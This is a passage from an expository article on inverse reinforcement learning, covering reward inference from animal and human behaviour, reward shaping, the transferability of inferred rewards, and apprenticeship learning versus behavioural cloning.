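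Granatosky still considers energy savings an important benefit of changing gait, but suggests that unsteadiness may trigger the change. Natural selection may have favored animals that save energy, while the animals respond to a wobble that usually appears at about the speed where changing gait saves energy. Such an animal would act as if it were saving energy until someone changed its stability without changing how much energy it used. What an animal appears to be optimizing therefore depends partly on the range of conditions in which the observer has seen it.

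### Rewards inferred from worms, mice and taxi drivers

The studies Russell listed tested rewards that researchers had thought of in advance. Biologists have only recently begun to use inverse reinforcement learning instead.

In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues applied the method to *C. elegans*, a roundworm about a millimeter long. Worms raised at a constant temperature with plenty of food later seek out that temperature, while starved worms avoid it. The researchers filmed worms on a surface that was warmer at one end and extracted hundreds of individual tracks. They described a worm's state by the temperature it was experiencing and how that temperature was changing.

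For well-fed worms, the recovered reward depended on both variables and accounted for two patterns of movement, heading toward the familiar temperature and crawling along a line of constant temperature. For starved worms, it depended on the temperature alone. *Integrating inverse reinforcement learning into data-driven mechanistic computational models*, which proposes using similar methods on cancer cells, points out that these results reproduced what biologists already knew about the worms. This gives some support to the method, but predicting something unknown would be a stronger test.

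The same review describes a study by Ashwood and colleagues, who filmed mice in a maze. Some of the mice had restricted access to water and others did not. A thirsty mouse will head for water, drink, and then perhaps explore or go home, so no single reward for each place in the maze would explain its whole route. Ashwood and colleagues instead combined several maps of the maze, each with its own reward for every location, and let the weight on each map change over time:

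$$R_t(s) = w_1(t)\,M_1(s) + w_2(t)\,M_2(s) + \cdots$$

They found different changing rewards for the two groups.

This solves the problem of the animal that runs errands, whose behavior Ng and Russell's original method would explain with a reward of zero. But if the weights can change too freely, they can fit any behavior. Suppose a mouse passes 20 junctions, and at each one it can turn toward the water or toward home. There are just over a million possible sequences of turns. A mouse with one unchanging goal could produce only two of them, and a mouse that changed its goal at most once could produce 40. If the goal can change at every junction, every sequence fits, so the observer learns nothing by fitting one. The method therefore has to limit how quickly the reward changes, or be given the times of the changes, as in the snake simulation by Zhu and colleagues.

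Another option is to include thirst in the state. The mouse's reward function would then stay the same, with water worth more when the mouse was thirsty. A camera can't record thirst, so the observer would have to infer it from the same movements. The two descriptions may fit a film of the mouse equally well, but giving the mouse a drink before it enters the maze could distinguish them. It should still head for the water if its goals change on a fixed schedule, but explore or go home sooner if they depend on thirst.

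The best-known early example with people is a study of taxi drivers by Ziebart and colleagues, who applied their maximum entropy method to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. They treated the road network as an MDP with hundreds of thousands of states and gave each stretch of road a negative reward that depended on about 20 features, such as the type of road and the number of lanes. The inferred weights on these features represent the drivers' preferences. The researchers used them to recommend routes, including some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic.

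They also used them to predict where a driver was going from the first part of the route. This works because drivers rarely make large detours. Suppose a driver has been on the road for 10 minutes and is now 10 minutes from the airport and 11 minutes from the stadium. The fastest route from the starting point takes 20 minutes to the airport and 12 to the stadium. The driver has therefore wasted no time if the destination is the airport, but 9 minutes if it is the stadium. If both destinations were equally likely at the start, a softmax rule with a $\sigma$ of 3 minutes now makes the airport about 20 times as likely as the stadium.

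Predicting a driver's destination is a harder test than reproducing the routes in the data, because the reward function must also score roads the driver hasn't yet taken.

### When the agent has mistaken beliefs

The worm and taxi studies assume that the observer and the agent have the same model of the environment. Neuroscientists often can't assume this, because an animal in a virtual world may misjudge how far it has moved.

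In the firefly task, a target flashes briefly and the subject has to steer to where it was, using only the moving pattern of the ground to judge its speed. The trial ends when the subject stops, and it gets a reward if it is close enough. Suppose the firefly was 10 meters away and the subject stops after 8. The subject may have a false belief about its speed. If it thinks it is moving 25% faster than it is, it will believe it has arrived. Or the explanation may lie in its reward function, if it knows it is 2 meters short but doesn't think the remaining distance is worth the effort.

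It takes several trials, with different distances and rewards, to tell whether a subject stops short of a target because it overestimates its speed or because it dislikes effort. If it overestimates its speed, it should stop 20% short at every distance. If it dislikes effort, it should give up mostly on distant targets, and should go farther when the experimenter offers a larger reward.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* infers a subject's reward function and its beliefs about the task together. The method first trains a neural network to act optimally for many combinations of reward and belief, then searches for the combination under which the observed path is most likely. Because the observer can't see what the subject sensed, the method fills in the most probable sensations given the subject's actual position.

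Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow tested their method only on simulated subjects because they knew the true settings for them. The method recovered those settings to within the error expected from the limited data, in both a one-dimensional and a two-dimensional version of the task. They eventually aimed to study real animals, but warned that a good fit wouldn't show that an animal really belongs to the family of agents the method considers.

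### Explanation or redescription

Their warning leads to the main objection to this use of inverse reinforcement learning. Every fixed policy is optimal under some reward function, so it isn't surprising when a researcher finds a reward function that fits the behavior. Saying that the worm crawls toward 20 degrees because it finds 20 degrees rewarding may only restate that it crawls toward 20 degrees.

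The usual reply is that an inferred reward explains an animal's behavior if it predicts what the animal will do in new conditions. To test this, a researcher has to infer the reward in one setting, keep it fixed, and work out the optimal behavior in a changed setting before looking at what the animal does there.

Predicting held-out data from the original conditions isn't enough to show that a worm is pursuing a reward. A worm acting from habit would behave the same way in that data, so a policy copied from its movements might predict it as well as an inferred reward would. The copied policy and the inferred reward make different predictions only when conditions change, as in the two-state world with the swapped wiring. For a taxi driver, the test might be whether the inferred reward predicts the driver's route when a bridge is closed.

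By this standard, the evidence from worms and mice is fairly weak. The researchers studied the animals in two conditions but fitted a separate reward in each. This shows that thirst or starvation changes the inferred reward, which is useful but unsurprising. In a stronger test, a researcher would infer a mouse's reward in one maze, then move the water or block a corridor and predict its new route without refitting. The error weights inferred in the 1965 study of human operators varied so widely between conditions that they would often have failed such a test.

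The horse experiments come closer to the standard, although none of them used an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. Hoyt and Taylor proposed the energy explanation from measurements on level ground, and it correctly predicted that horses would start galloping at a lower speed on a slope. More importantly, Wickler and colleagues used oxygen consumption to measure how much energy each gait required, instead of inferring it from the horses' choices. The explanation would therefore have failed if the horses had changed gait at a speed other than the predicted one, as Farley and Taylor's horses did.

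## Reward as a short and transferable description of a task

An engineer also needs an inferred reward to work in new conditions, because a robot seldom does its job exactly where it watched the demonstration. Abbeel and Ng wrote that all of reinforcement learning rests on the assumption that the reward function, not the policy or the value function, is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of a task. They gave this assumption as a reason for inferring rewards but did not test it.

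Accounts differ on where the claim came from. The Gradient quotes almost the same sentence from Ng and Russell's 2000 paper, and *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) also credits that paper with the idea. Arora and Doshi trace the part about transfer to Russell's 1998 abstract.

### Counting bits

Suppose a robot has to reach one square of a 10 × 10 grid and can move in four directions. A policy table lists an action for each of the 100 squares. Each action takes 2 bits to record, so the table takes 200 bits. The reward function is 1 in the goal square and 0 everywhere else, so recording it only requires naming the goal, which takes 7 bits.

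The difference in length between a policy and a reward function grows with the size of the grid. Abbeel and Ng used a 128 × 128 grid, for which a policy table takes 32,768 bits. They divided the grid into 64 regions and gave each region a 10% chance of carrying a reward. The reward function takes about 114 bits, of which 64 mark which regions have rewards and about 50 record the sizes of the six or so rewards at 8 bits each.

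Course slides from the University of Toronto make the same comparison in general terms, describing the reward as "often fairly succinct" and the policy as "typically very complex". In chess, an extreme case, the reward function fits on one line, but nobody has written down an optimal policy.

### What the count leaves out

To choose its moves, the robot needs an environment model as well as the seven-bit reward. Written as a table with one entry for each action in each square, the model has 400 entries of 7 bits each, or 2,800 bits. For a single errand, the policy table is therefore much shorter than the reward and the model together.

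The robot can reuse the model across errands, though. Each new errand adds 200 bits as a policy table and 7 bits as a goal, so the rewards and model together are shorter than the policy tables from the 15th errand on. A model can also be much shorter than its table, since a rule such as "Each action moves the robot one square unless there is a wall" describes the whole grid.

The robot also has to plan. With value iteration, information about the goal spreads one square per sweep, so it takes up to 18 sweeps to reach the far corner. Each sweep evaluates 400 square-action pairs, for a total of up to 7,200 evaluations. A robot with a policy table looks up one entry per step.

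The comparison is also slightly unfair to the policy, because it describes the policy with a table and the reward with a rule. For a robot that already has the model and can plan, "do whatever is best for reaching square 57" completely describes a policy and is about as short as the reward. Likewise, "1 point for following this policy" completely describes a reward. In a single known environment, then, the shortest description of a policy is about as long as the shortest description of a reward that produces it. A reward is more useful when people find it easier to write, or when the robot will use it in more than one environment.

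### Tasks with short policies

For a patient with high blood pressure, the policy is short enough to fit on the label: take one tablet every morning. A reward function would have to weigh the risk of a stroke against side effects and the nuisance of taking tablets for life, and finding the right dose from it would require a model of the patient's circulation. Behavioral cloning assumes a simple policy, as the Toronto slides point out, and that assumption holds for tasks like this one.

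A reward function can't express some tasks. Researchers at Google DeepMind (2021) asked whether every task has a reward function that conveys it, including tasks defined as a set of acceptable policies. In the two-state world, suppose the agent's only instruction is to press the same button in both states. The instruction takes one sentence, and two policies satisfy it: always "stay" and always "move".

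A reward function for this task would have to make always pressing "stay" and always pressing "move" both optimal. Each button would then be a best action in both A and B, so the agent could press "stay" in A and "move" in B and do equally well, although the instruction forbids it. A reward that depends only on the state and action therefore cannot express the task. The designer would have to add something to the state, such as the last button the agent pressed.

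### One wrong number

"Robust" is the vaguest word in the claim. If it means that small errors in the description do little harm, the reward can be the worse choice.

Suppose a run in the 10 × 10 grid ends when the robot reaches the goal and collects its reward of 1. One wrong entry in the policy table affects the robot only if its route crosses that square, though it may then get stuck. If the reward function instead wrongly assigns a reward of 1 to an ordinary square where the robot can stay, staying there forever is worth 10 at a discount factor of 0.9. Even from 18 steps away, this is worth about 1.5, more than the goal, so the robot heads for the wrong square from everywhere on the grid.

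Arora and Doshi warn that two reward functions that agree almost everywhere may produce very different behavior. They therefore recommend measuring the accuracy of an inferred reward by comparing how well the resulting policies perform under the true reward.

If "robust" means that the description still holds when the environment changes, it means much the same as "transferable". Arora and Doshi argue that even a slight change, such as more noise in the transitions, probably makes a policy unusable, while the reward function still applies. If the new environment has extra states, the designer only has to extend the reward function to cover them.

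### Swapping the buttons again

This argument works for the true reward, but an observer has only an inferred one. If the observer of the two-state world allows the reward to depend on the action as well as the state, the two rewards in the table both explain why the agent moves from A and stays in B.

| Reward for pressing | "Stay" in A | "Move" in A | "Stay" in B | "Move" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
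| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Alternative reward | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |

The alternative reward gives 0 to each action the observer saw and −0.9 to each action the observer didn't see. More observations wouldn't help the observer choose between the two rewards. Even if the agent sometimes makes mistakes, as described by the softmax formula, it presses each button as often under one reward as under the other.

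If the wiring of the two buttons is swapped, as before, and both agents know it, the agent with the true reward again gets from A to B and earns 9. The agent with the alternative reward presses "move" in A, because its reward doesn't penalize this, and stays in A forever. It earns 0 under the true reward.

The learner given the alternative reward did exactly what a learner that had copied the button presses would do, and it would do so under any wiring. It always gets a total of 0, the highest possible, by pressing the buttons the observer saw. The alternative is the old policy written as a reward, so it transfers no better than the policy.

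An inferred reward helps an observer in a new environment only if it separates what the agent wanted from how the old environment worked.

### Reward shaping

The alternative reward comes from *reward shaping*, in which engineers deliberately add bonuses to a reward to help an agent learn faster. In an example from University of Edinburgh lecture slides, a chess program gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, plus 0.1 for capturing a pawn, 0.2 for a bishop and 0.5 for a queen. These bonuses can change the best move. At a discount factor of 0.99, checkmate now is worth 1, but taking the queen first and giving checkmate two moves later is worth about 1.48.

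The potential-based bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell described avoid this problem. If $\Phi(s)$ is the potential of state $s$, the shaped reward is

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a) + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s'$ is the state the agent reaches. Adding up the discounted bonuses along any trajectory gives

$$\left[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\right] + \gamma\left[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\right] + \cdots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

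Every term cancels except the first potential, which depends only on where the agent starts. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that this is the only kind of bonus that always preserves the best policy. Apart from multiplying the reward by a positive number, any other change may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the environment.

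For an engineer, this is a useful guarantee. For an observer, it means that a whole family of rewards leads to the same behavior. Taking the optimal values from the two-state world as the potential, 9 for A and 10 for B, gives the alternative reward:

- "stay" in A: 0 + 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9
- "move" in A: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0
- "stay" in B: 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0
- "move" in B: 1 + 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −0.9

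These numbers are the agent's *advantages*, which measure how much worse each action is than the best one. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the advantage function a valid but heavily "entangled" reward, because it scores each action relative to the best one in the environment where the observer learned the function.

The problem arises because the observer attaches these numbers to the buttons. The potential depends on the state the agent reaches, and after the swap each button leads to a different state. If the observer had attached the numbers to the moves between states instead (0 for ending up in B and −0.9 for ending up in A), the agent would have reached B after the swap.

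Even then, a shaped reward can fail if the discount factor changes. Take a potential of 10 for A and 0 for B. The shaped rewards are then:

| Step | A to A | A to B | B to A | B to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward | −1 | −10 | 10 | 1 |

At a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy is still to go to B and stay there. But a robot that uses this reward with a discount factor of 0.5 goes to A and stays there, because the bonuses no longer cancel and each arrival in A earns an extra reward of 4. With the true reward, the robot would still go to B.

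In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study this problem for the standard models of how an agent's behavior depends on its reward. They conclude that an observer can't guarantee that the inferred reward will transfer robustly to an environment with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor.

### Rewards that depend only on the state

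Fu and colleagues address this problem by requiring the inferred reward to depend only on the state. This rules out the alternative reward in the two-state world, which gives different numbers to two actions in the same state.

If the agent follows the softmax formula, this restriction lets the observer learn much more. With $\sigma = 1$, the log of the odds that the agent in B stays rather than moves is $0.9\,(R(B) - R(A))$. An agent that stays 71% of the time has a difference of 1 between its rewards, while a difference of 5 would make it stay 99% of the time. A perfect optimizer would stay every time in both cases. An observer who knows $\sigma$ can therefore infer the size of the difference from how often the agent makes mistakes.

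Fu and colleagues proved that this works more generally. If the true reward depends only on the state, and the observer finds a state-only reward that accounts for the softmax behavior, the two rewards differ by at most a constant. The environment has to meet a technical condition, which holds, for example, if the agent can stay put in every state and eventually get from any state to any other. They also state a converse: a reward that works under all transition probabilities must depend only on the state. As stated, the converse is too strong, because the shaped reward attached to moves between states is a counterexample.

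Their algorithm, *adversarial inverse reinforcement learning*, alternates between two steps. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from those of the learner's current policy, then improves the policy so that the classifier finds it harder to tell them apart. The classifier's score for a step contains a reward term and a shaping term:

$$f(s, s') = g(s) + \gamma\,h(s') - h(s)$$

The shaping term $h$ absorbs the effects of the environment, so they don't end up in $g$. When the outcome of each action is certain and the true reward depends only on the state, the best possible $g$ is the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ is the value function plus a constant. An engineer can then discard $h$ and use $g$ in a new environment.

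Researchers had usually judged an inferred reward by how well an agent did with it in the original environment. Fu and colleagues compare this to testing on the training set. They changed the environment after learning the reward. In these simulated tests, their state-only rewards still led to optimal or nearly optimal behavior, while methods that did not account for shaping failed. When the environment stayed the same, their algorithm did about as well as a leading imitation method that recovers no reward.

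The restriction rules out rewards for effort, which depend on what the agent does as well as where it is. It also does little to help an observer identify the reward when the agent never makes mistakes. In the three rooms from earlier, an agent that values room 2 at 0.5 and room 3 at 1 always goes right, and so does an agent that values only room 3. If someone locks the door to room 3, the first agent should still go to room 2, where it can collect a total of 4.5. A robot that has inferred that only room 3 is valuable has no reason to leave room 1.

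### Observing the agent in two environments

An observer can avoid the restriction by watching the same agent under different transition probabilities. In the two-state world, one observation after the wiring change is enough to reject the alternative reward, because the agent presses "stay" in A where the alternative predicts "move". If the agent follows the softmax formula, its behavior under the two wirings determines all four rewards up to a constant.

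Earlier researchers worked out exactly when two environments are enough, but they assumed that the observer knows the agent's policy perfectly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed that the earlier condition can fail with real data. In their example, an agent wants to be in the second of two states but has almost no control over where it goes. In one environment, it lands in the first state 75% of the time, whatever it does. In the other, it lands there 25% of the time, except that one action in one state changes that probability very slightly.

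With so little influence, the agent acts almost at random. An observer could infer the opposite of the true reward and still explain the behavior nearly perfectly. The two environments pass the earlier test, because the slight difference would be enough for someone who knew the policy exactly. But in a third environment where the agent's actions matter, the reversed reward leads the agent away from the state the true reward favors.

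Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure *how* different two environments are. Data from one environment leaves many possible rewards, which one can picture as a line on a map, and data from another environment gives a second line. The true reward is where they cross. Real data blurs both lines, and if they are nearly parallel, the blurred lines overlap over a long stretch. The angle between them, $\theta$, determines how well the inferred reward transfers:

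$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat{\varepsilon}}{\eta\,\sigma_R\,\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

Here $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is how far the agent's behavior falls short of optimal under the inferred reward, and $\varepsilon$ is the most a learner could lose by using that reward in any new environment. The constants $\eta$ and $\sigma_R$ depend on the problem. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 multiplies the bound by about 90.

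The bound is too loose to use as a practical estimate. For the usual softmax agent, one factor in the bound grows exponentially with the agent's horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and moderate randomness, that factor alone is about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants tend to be large and describe the result as a worst case. They also show that a reward inferred from one environment transfers approximately to environments that are similar enough.

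They tested the idea on a grid where wind sometimes pushes the agent an extra square. The observer saw one expert in a north wind and another in an east wind, then used the inferred reward in two new settings. One had a south wind, and the other had still air and rearranged action buttons, a larger version of the swapped wiring. The inferred rewards transferred better when the wind was stronger, because a strong wind makes the two training environments differ more.

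### Choosing where to watch

Expert demonstrations are hard to collect, so it matters which environments an observer picks. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments. It first goes through the available ones in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each demonstration in the environment that should reveal most about what is still uncertain.

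They compared this method with others on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method got 100 demonstrations from a simulated softmax expert. The table shows each method's worst loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100 (lower is better). In one test, the ten training environments were about equally different from one another, and in the other, some were much more alike than others.

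| What the learner inferred or copied | Evenly different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward, from one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Policy, from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Reward, from all ten in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, learner chooses after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward, learner chooses from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |

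In both tests, a policy copied from demonstrations in a single environment transferred better than a reward inferred from them. This is the opposite of what the claim about transferable rewards predicts, but it is consistent with the two-state example. The rewards could depend on actions as well as states, so demonstrations from one environment were not enough to separate the reward from that environment's transitions.

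Inferred rewards did better than copied policies when the learner saw several environments. But when the ten environments differed unevenly, going through all of them in turn produced a reward barely better than a policy copied from one environment. The learner did much better when it could choose which environments to see.

Villin and colleagues proved that more demonstrations reduce only part of a learner's possible loss in a new environment. The rest comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but don't affect behavior in any of the training environments, and only a different set of training environments can reduce it.

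The guarantees assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner knows how random the expert's choices are, although errors in the second assumption only add to the loss. The largest environment in the experiments had 49 states. The method also requires an environment that can be changed easily. A robotics lab can vary the weight or friction of an object, but a researcher studying city drivers cannot change the roads.

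In a second experiment, the learner chose among 100 mazes in which an expert looked for three goals of different value. After 20 demonstrations, it did as well as a learner that had seen 100 demonstrations by going through the mazes in turn. Surprisingly, it often picked mazes where walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows the learner that the expert values all the squares within reach equally.

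## Learning from expert demonstrators

The third reason for inferring rewards is that an expert can often demonstrate a task whose reward nobody can write down. Abbeel and Ng give the example of a driving instructor, who can show a young adult how to drive much more easily than specify how many points to deduct for each hazard. The aim of apprenticeship learning is for the machine to perform the task well, so the inferred reward matters only if it helps with that.

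A machine can also try to learn from an expert by copying. Researchers had been working on this approach for about a decade when Russell posed his question in 1998.

### Copying a driver and a pilot

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a neural network that steered a van along a road. Its main inputs were a 30 by 32 video image and an 8 by 32 image from a laser range finder. The inputs fed 29 hidden units, which fed 45 steering units, each representing a direction between sharp left and sharp right. The van steered in the direction of the most active unit.

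Pomerleau first trained the network on artificial road images rather than on a human driver, because filming enough roads in enough conditions was impractical. A program generated 1,200 images and calculated the right steering direction for each, the one that would bring the van to the center of the road 7 meters ahead. After 40 passes through these images, the network came within two units of the right direction on about 90% of new artificial images.

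The network then drove a real van, a modified Chevy, at half a meter per second along a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the Carnegie Mellon campus in sunny fall weather. Another group at the university had driven the same course twice as fast with conventional image processing. But conventional software had taken the university's researchers many months to develop and tune, while the network trained in half an hour.

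Pomerleau hoped to train the network on real images while a person drove, but foresaw that it would also need examples of returning to the center of the road after a mistake. A good driver rarely strays from the center, so would provide few of these. In a later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau reported that the network could learn to drive in under five minutes from a human driver's demonstration, on roads that ranged from single unpaved lanes to several marked ones.

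In *Learning to Fly*, Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992) built an autopilot by copying pilots. According to *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples*, three pilots flew a simulated Cessna 150 through the same flight plan 30 times while the simulator logged the state of the aircraft and the pilot's actions. A learning program turned the log into a decision tree, a series of tests on the state that ends in an action. Sammut and colleagues converted the tree into an autopilot and tested it on the same flight plan.

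The tree connected the situations in one flight plan to actions, without any record of what the pilot was trying to achieve. Isaac and Sammut's *Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (2003) described a program that learned the pilot's goals separately from the control skill needed to reach them. The program could then reuse the learned maneuvers on a flight path that included new ones. Sammut had helped develop behavioral cloning, and the paper was a step from copying actions toward inferring their purpose.

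### Why replaying a movement failed

Atkeson and Schaal (1997), in *Learning tasks from a single demonstration*, had done something similar with a robot arm. A person showed the robot once how to swing a pendulum upright. Atkeson and Schaal reported in *Robot learning from demonstration* (1997) that mimicking the demonstrated motion wasn't enough.

The physics of a pendulum suggests why. The arm moves the pendulum only indirectly, and swinging it from hanging to upright takes a fixed amount of energy. If the robot's arm follows the person's movement slightly less sharply, or the pivot has a little more friction, the pendulum ends up with less energy. A shortfall of 5% leaves it about 26 degrees short of upright, and it falls back. A replayed movement doesn't correct for this because it doesn't depend on where the pendulum is.

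Atkeson and Schaal's robot learned a reward function from a person's demonstration and a model of the task from its own repeated attempts. A planner used both to compute a movement that suited the robot's arm, though it might differ from the person's movement. Atkeson and Schaal found that the approach also let the robot learn quickly.

Atkeson and Schaal used a much narrower reward function than Russell had in mind. They chose its form in advance, and the demonstration supplied only the trajectory. According to Abbeel and Ng, the function penalized the squared deviation from that trajectory. This approach works for a pendulum, which can follow much the same path every time. On a highway, the traffic is different on every trip, so a car that retraced the expert's path could hit another vehicle.

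### Matching the expert's feature totals

Abbeel and Ng wanted a learner that could handle new traffic. Like Ng and Russell, they built the reward from $k$ known features and wrote it as $R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$, where the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up the results. Each feature lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy accumulates on average:

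$$\mu(\pi) = E\left[\phi(s_0) + \gamma\phi(s_1) + \gamma^2\phi(s_2) + \cdots \mid \pi\right]$$

The feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$ are the feature totals in Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm. A policy's value is $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, so two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every set of weights $w$.

If the feature expectations are only close, the values are close too. Write $\mu_E$ for the expert's feature expectations and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ for the length of a vector. If the distance between $\mu(\pi)$ and $\mu_E$ is at most $\varepsilon$, then

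$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \le \lVert w \rVert \, \lVert \mu(\pi) - \mu_E \rVert \le \varepsilon$$

The first step holds because the dot product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths, and the second because the length of $w$ is at most 1.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, so no feature can total more than 10. The expert accumulates 6.0 for driving in the right lane and 1.0 for driving close behind another car, while the learner accumulates 5.7 and 1.4. The distance between these two pairs of totals is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$. The learner therefore does at most 0.5 worse than the expert whether the expert cares mostly about lanes, mostly about following distance, or equally about both, and it doesn't have to infer which.

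### The loop

Abbeel and Ng used a version of Ng and Russell's loop to find a policy with nearly the same feature expectations as the expert's. The loop guesses the reward weights, finds an optimal policy for them, adds it to a list of rivals, and guesses again. In each round, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm picks the weight vector of length at most 1 under which the expert beats every rival by the widest margin.

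They also added a definite stopping rule, which ends the loop when that margin is $\varepsilon$ or less. The loop's search includes the true weights, so at least one policy on the list comes within $\varepsilon$ of the expert under the true reward.

Limiting the length of $w$, instead of each weight separately, turns the search for weights from a linear program into a quadratic one. A *support vector machine* solves the same problem when it separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. Abbeel and Ng also give a simpler version, the *projection method*, which needs only basic vector arithmetic.

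In the three rooms from earlier, the expert always goes right and has feature totals of 1, 0.9 and 8.1. If the first rival always goes left, its totals are 10, 0 and 0. The best weights point from the rival's totals toward the expert's and are about −0.74, 0.07 and 0.67. The optimal policy for these weights is to always go right, so the loop stops after one round. Ng and Russell's version needed a second round because its linear program set every weight to its limit, which made room 2 as rewarding as room 3.

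Sometimes no single policy on the list resembles the expert. Suppose an expert in the two-state world starts in A, goes to B on half its runs and stays in A on the others. Its average totals are 5.5 for A and 4.5 for B. The loop starts with the policy of always staying, which has totals of 10 and 0, and then finds the policy of going to B, which has totals of 1 and 9. It then stops, because the expert's totals are exactly halfway between those of the two policies.

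The learner can match this expert by tossing a coin at the start of each run to decide which of the two policies to follow. Or a person can examine the listed policies and choose one. If the reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, going to B earns 9, twice the expert's 4.5. Tossing the coin earns the same as the expert, because a learner that matches an expert's totals also reproduces the expert's consistent mistakes.

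Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always stops and put a limit on the number of rounds. They also calculated how many demonstrations $m$ are enough for the learner to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2} \log \frac{2k}{\delta}$$

This formula depends on the number of features but not the number of states. The guarantee is conservative, though, and requires about 100,000 demonstrations for 64 features, 95% confidence and a permitted loss of a tenth of the highest possible value. If the true reward isn't exactly a weighted sum of the features, the possible loss grows in proportion to the weighted sum's largest error in any state.

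### The grid and the simulated highway

The first experiment used the 128 × 128 grid with 64 regions. Each region was one feature, and a few carried rewards. The agent could move in four directions, but 30% of its moves sent it in a random direction. The demonstrations came from an optimal policy.

Abbeel and Ng varied the number of demonstrations from one to 100,000 and compared their algorithm with three ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any square the expert had visited in the demonstrations and acted randomly elsewhere. The other two applied a single rule across each region. One always took the expert's most common action in that region, and the other chose each action as often as the expert had chosen it there.

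The algorithm came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the copying methods needed. Copying square by square is slow because a 100-step run visits at most 100 of the 16,384 squares, so the learner needs at least 164 runs to see the expert act in every square. The region-based rules did better than square-by-square copying at first but never reached the expert's level, since the best direction can differ within a region.

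The setup of the comparison favored the inference algorithm, whose features were exactly the regions that determined the true reward. The algorithm also had the transition probabilities and a way to find an optimal policy for any reward it guessed, whereas the copying methods used neither. Abbeel and Ng counted only the demonstrations, because they wanted to know how many times an expert has to show a task.

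In the second experiment, one of them drove a simulated car for two minutes in each of five styles, including some very dangerous ones. The car traveled at a constant 25 meters per second, faster than all the others, and could steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. The features were the car's five possible positions across the road and ten distances to the nearest car in its lane. The algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and then a person chose one of the policies by inspection. The table compares the demonstrations with the learned driving, as shares of driving time:

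| Style | Collisions, expert | Collisions, learner | Right lane, expert | Right lane, learner | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | 60% | 60% | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47% | 58% | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | 71% | 74% | −0.106 |
| Off the road on the right, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29% | 27% | 0.108 |
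| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0% | 0% | 0.009 |

The learner imitated each style recognizably. The inferred weights on collisions also make sense: negative for the careful drivers, positive for the ones who aimed at other cars, and close to zero for the one who ignored them. But this experiment didn't include a copying method, so it can't show that inferring a reward was necessary. Abbeel and Ng also couldn't measure how much reward the learner lost, since nobody had specified a true reward.

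Other weights are harder to interpret. In the fourth style, the car spent about 70% of its time off the road on the right, yet the weight for being there, 0.056, was slightly lower than the weight for the right lane, 0.059. The behavior depends on all 15 weights, including those for the distance to other cars, so one can't infer the driver's preferences from individual weights.

Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward. Its guarantees depend only on matching the expert's feature expectations. In the three-room example, the algorithm inferred weights of −0.74, 0.07 and 0.67 for an agent that may have cared only about room 3, and the resulting behavior was still perfect.

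Degeneracy is therefore harmless if the goal is only a car that drives well, but it is a problem for a biologist who wants to know what an animal values. The guarantee also holds only in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. If the roads change, two policies that used to accumulate the same features may no longer do so.

### How copying errors compound

In apprenticeship learning, the main argument for inferring the expert's reward function instead of copying the expert's actions is that a copied policy is reliable only in situations like those in the demonstrations. One small error can put the learner in a situation the expert never faced, where it is more likely to make another.

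Suppose a copied policy makes a mistake on 1% of its steps and can't recover after the first one. It spends about half a step off course on average in a 10-step task, and about 37 steps in a 100-step task. The task is ten times longer, but the time off course is about 70 times greater. If the policy could recover immediately, that time would grow only tenfold. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this relationship as quadratic, since the errors add up along the trajectory.

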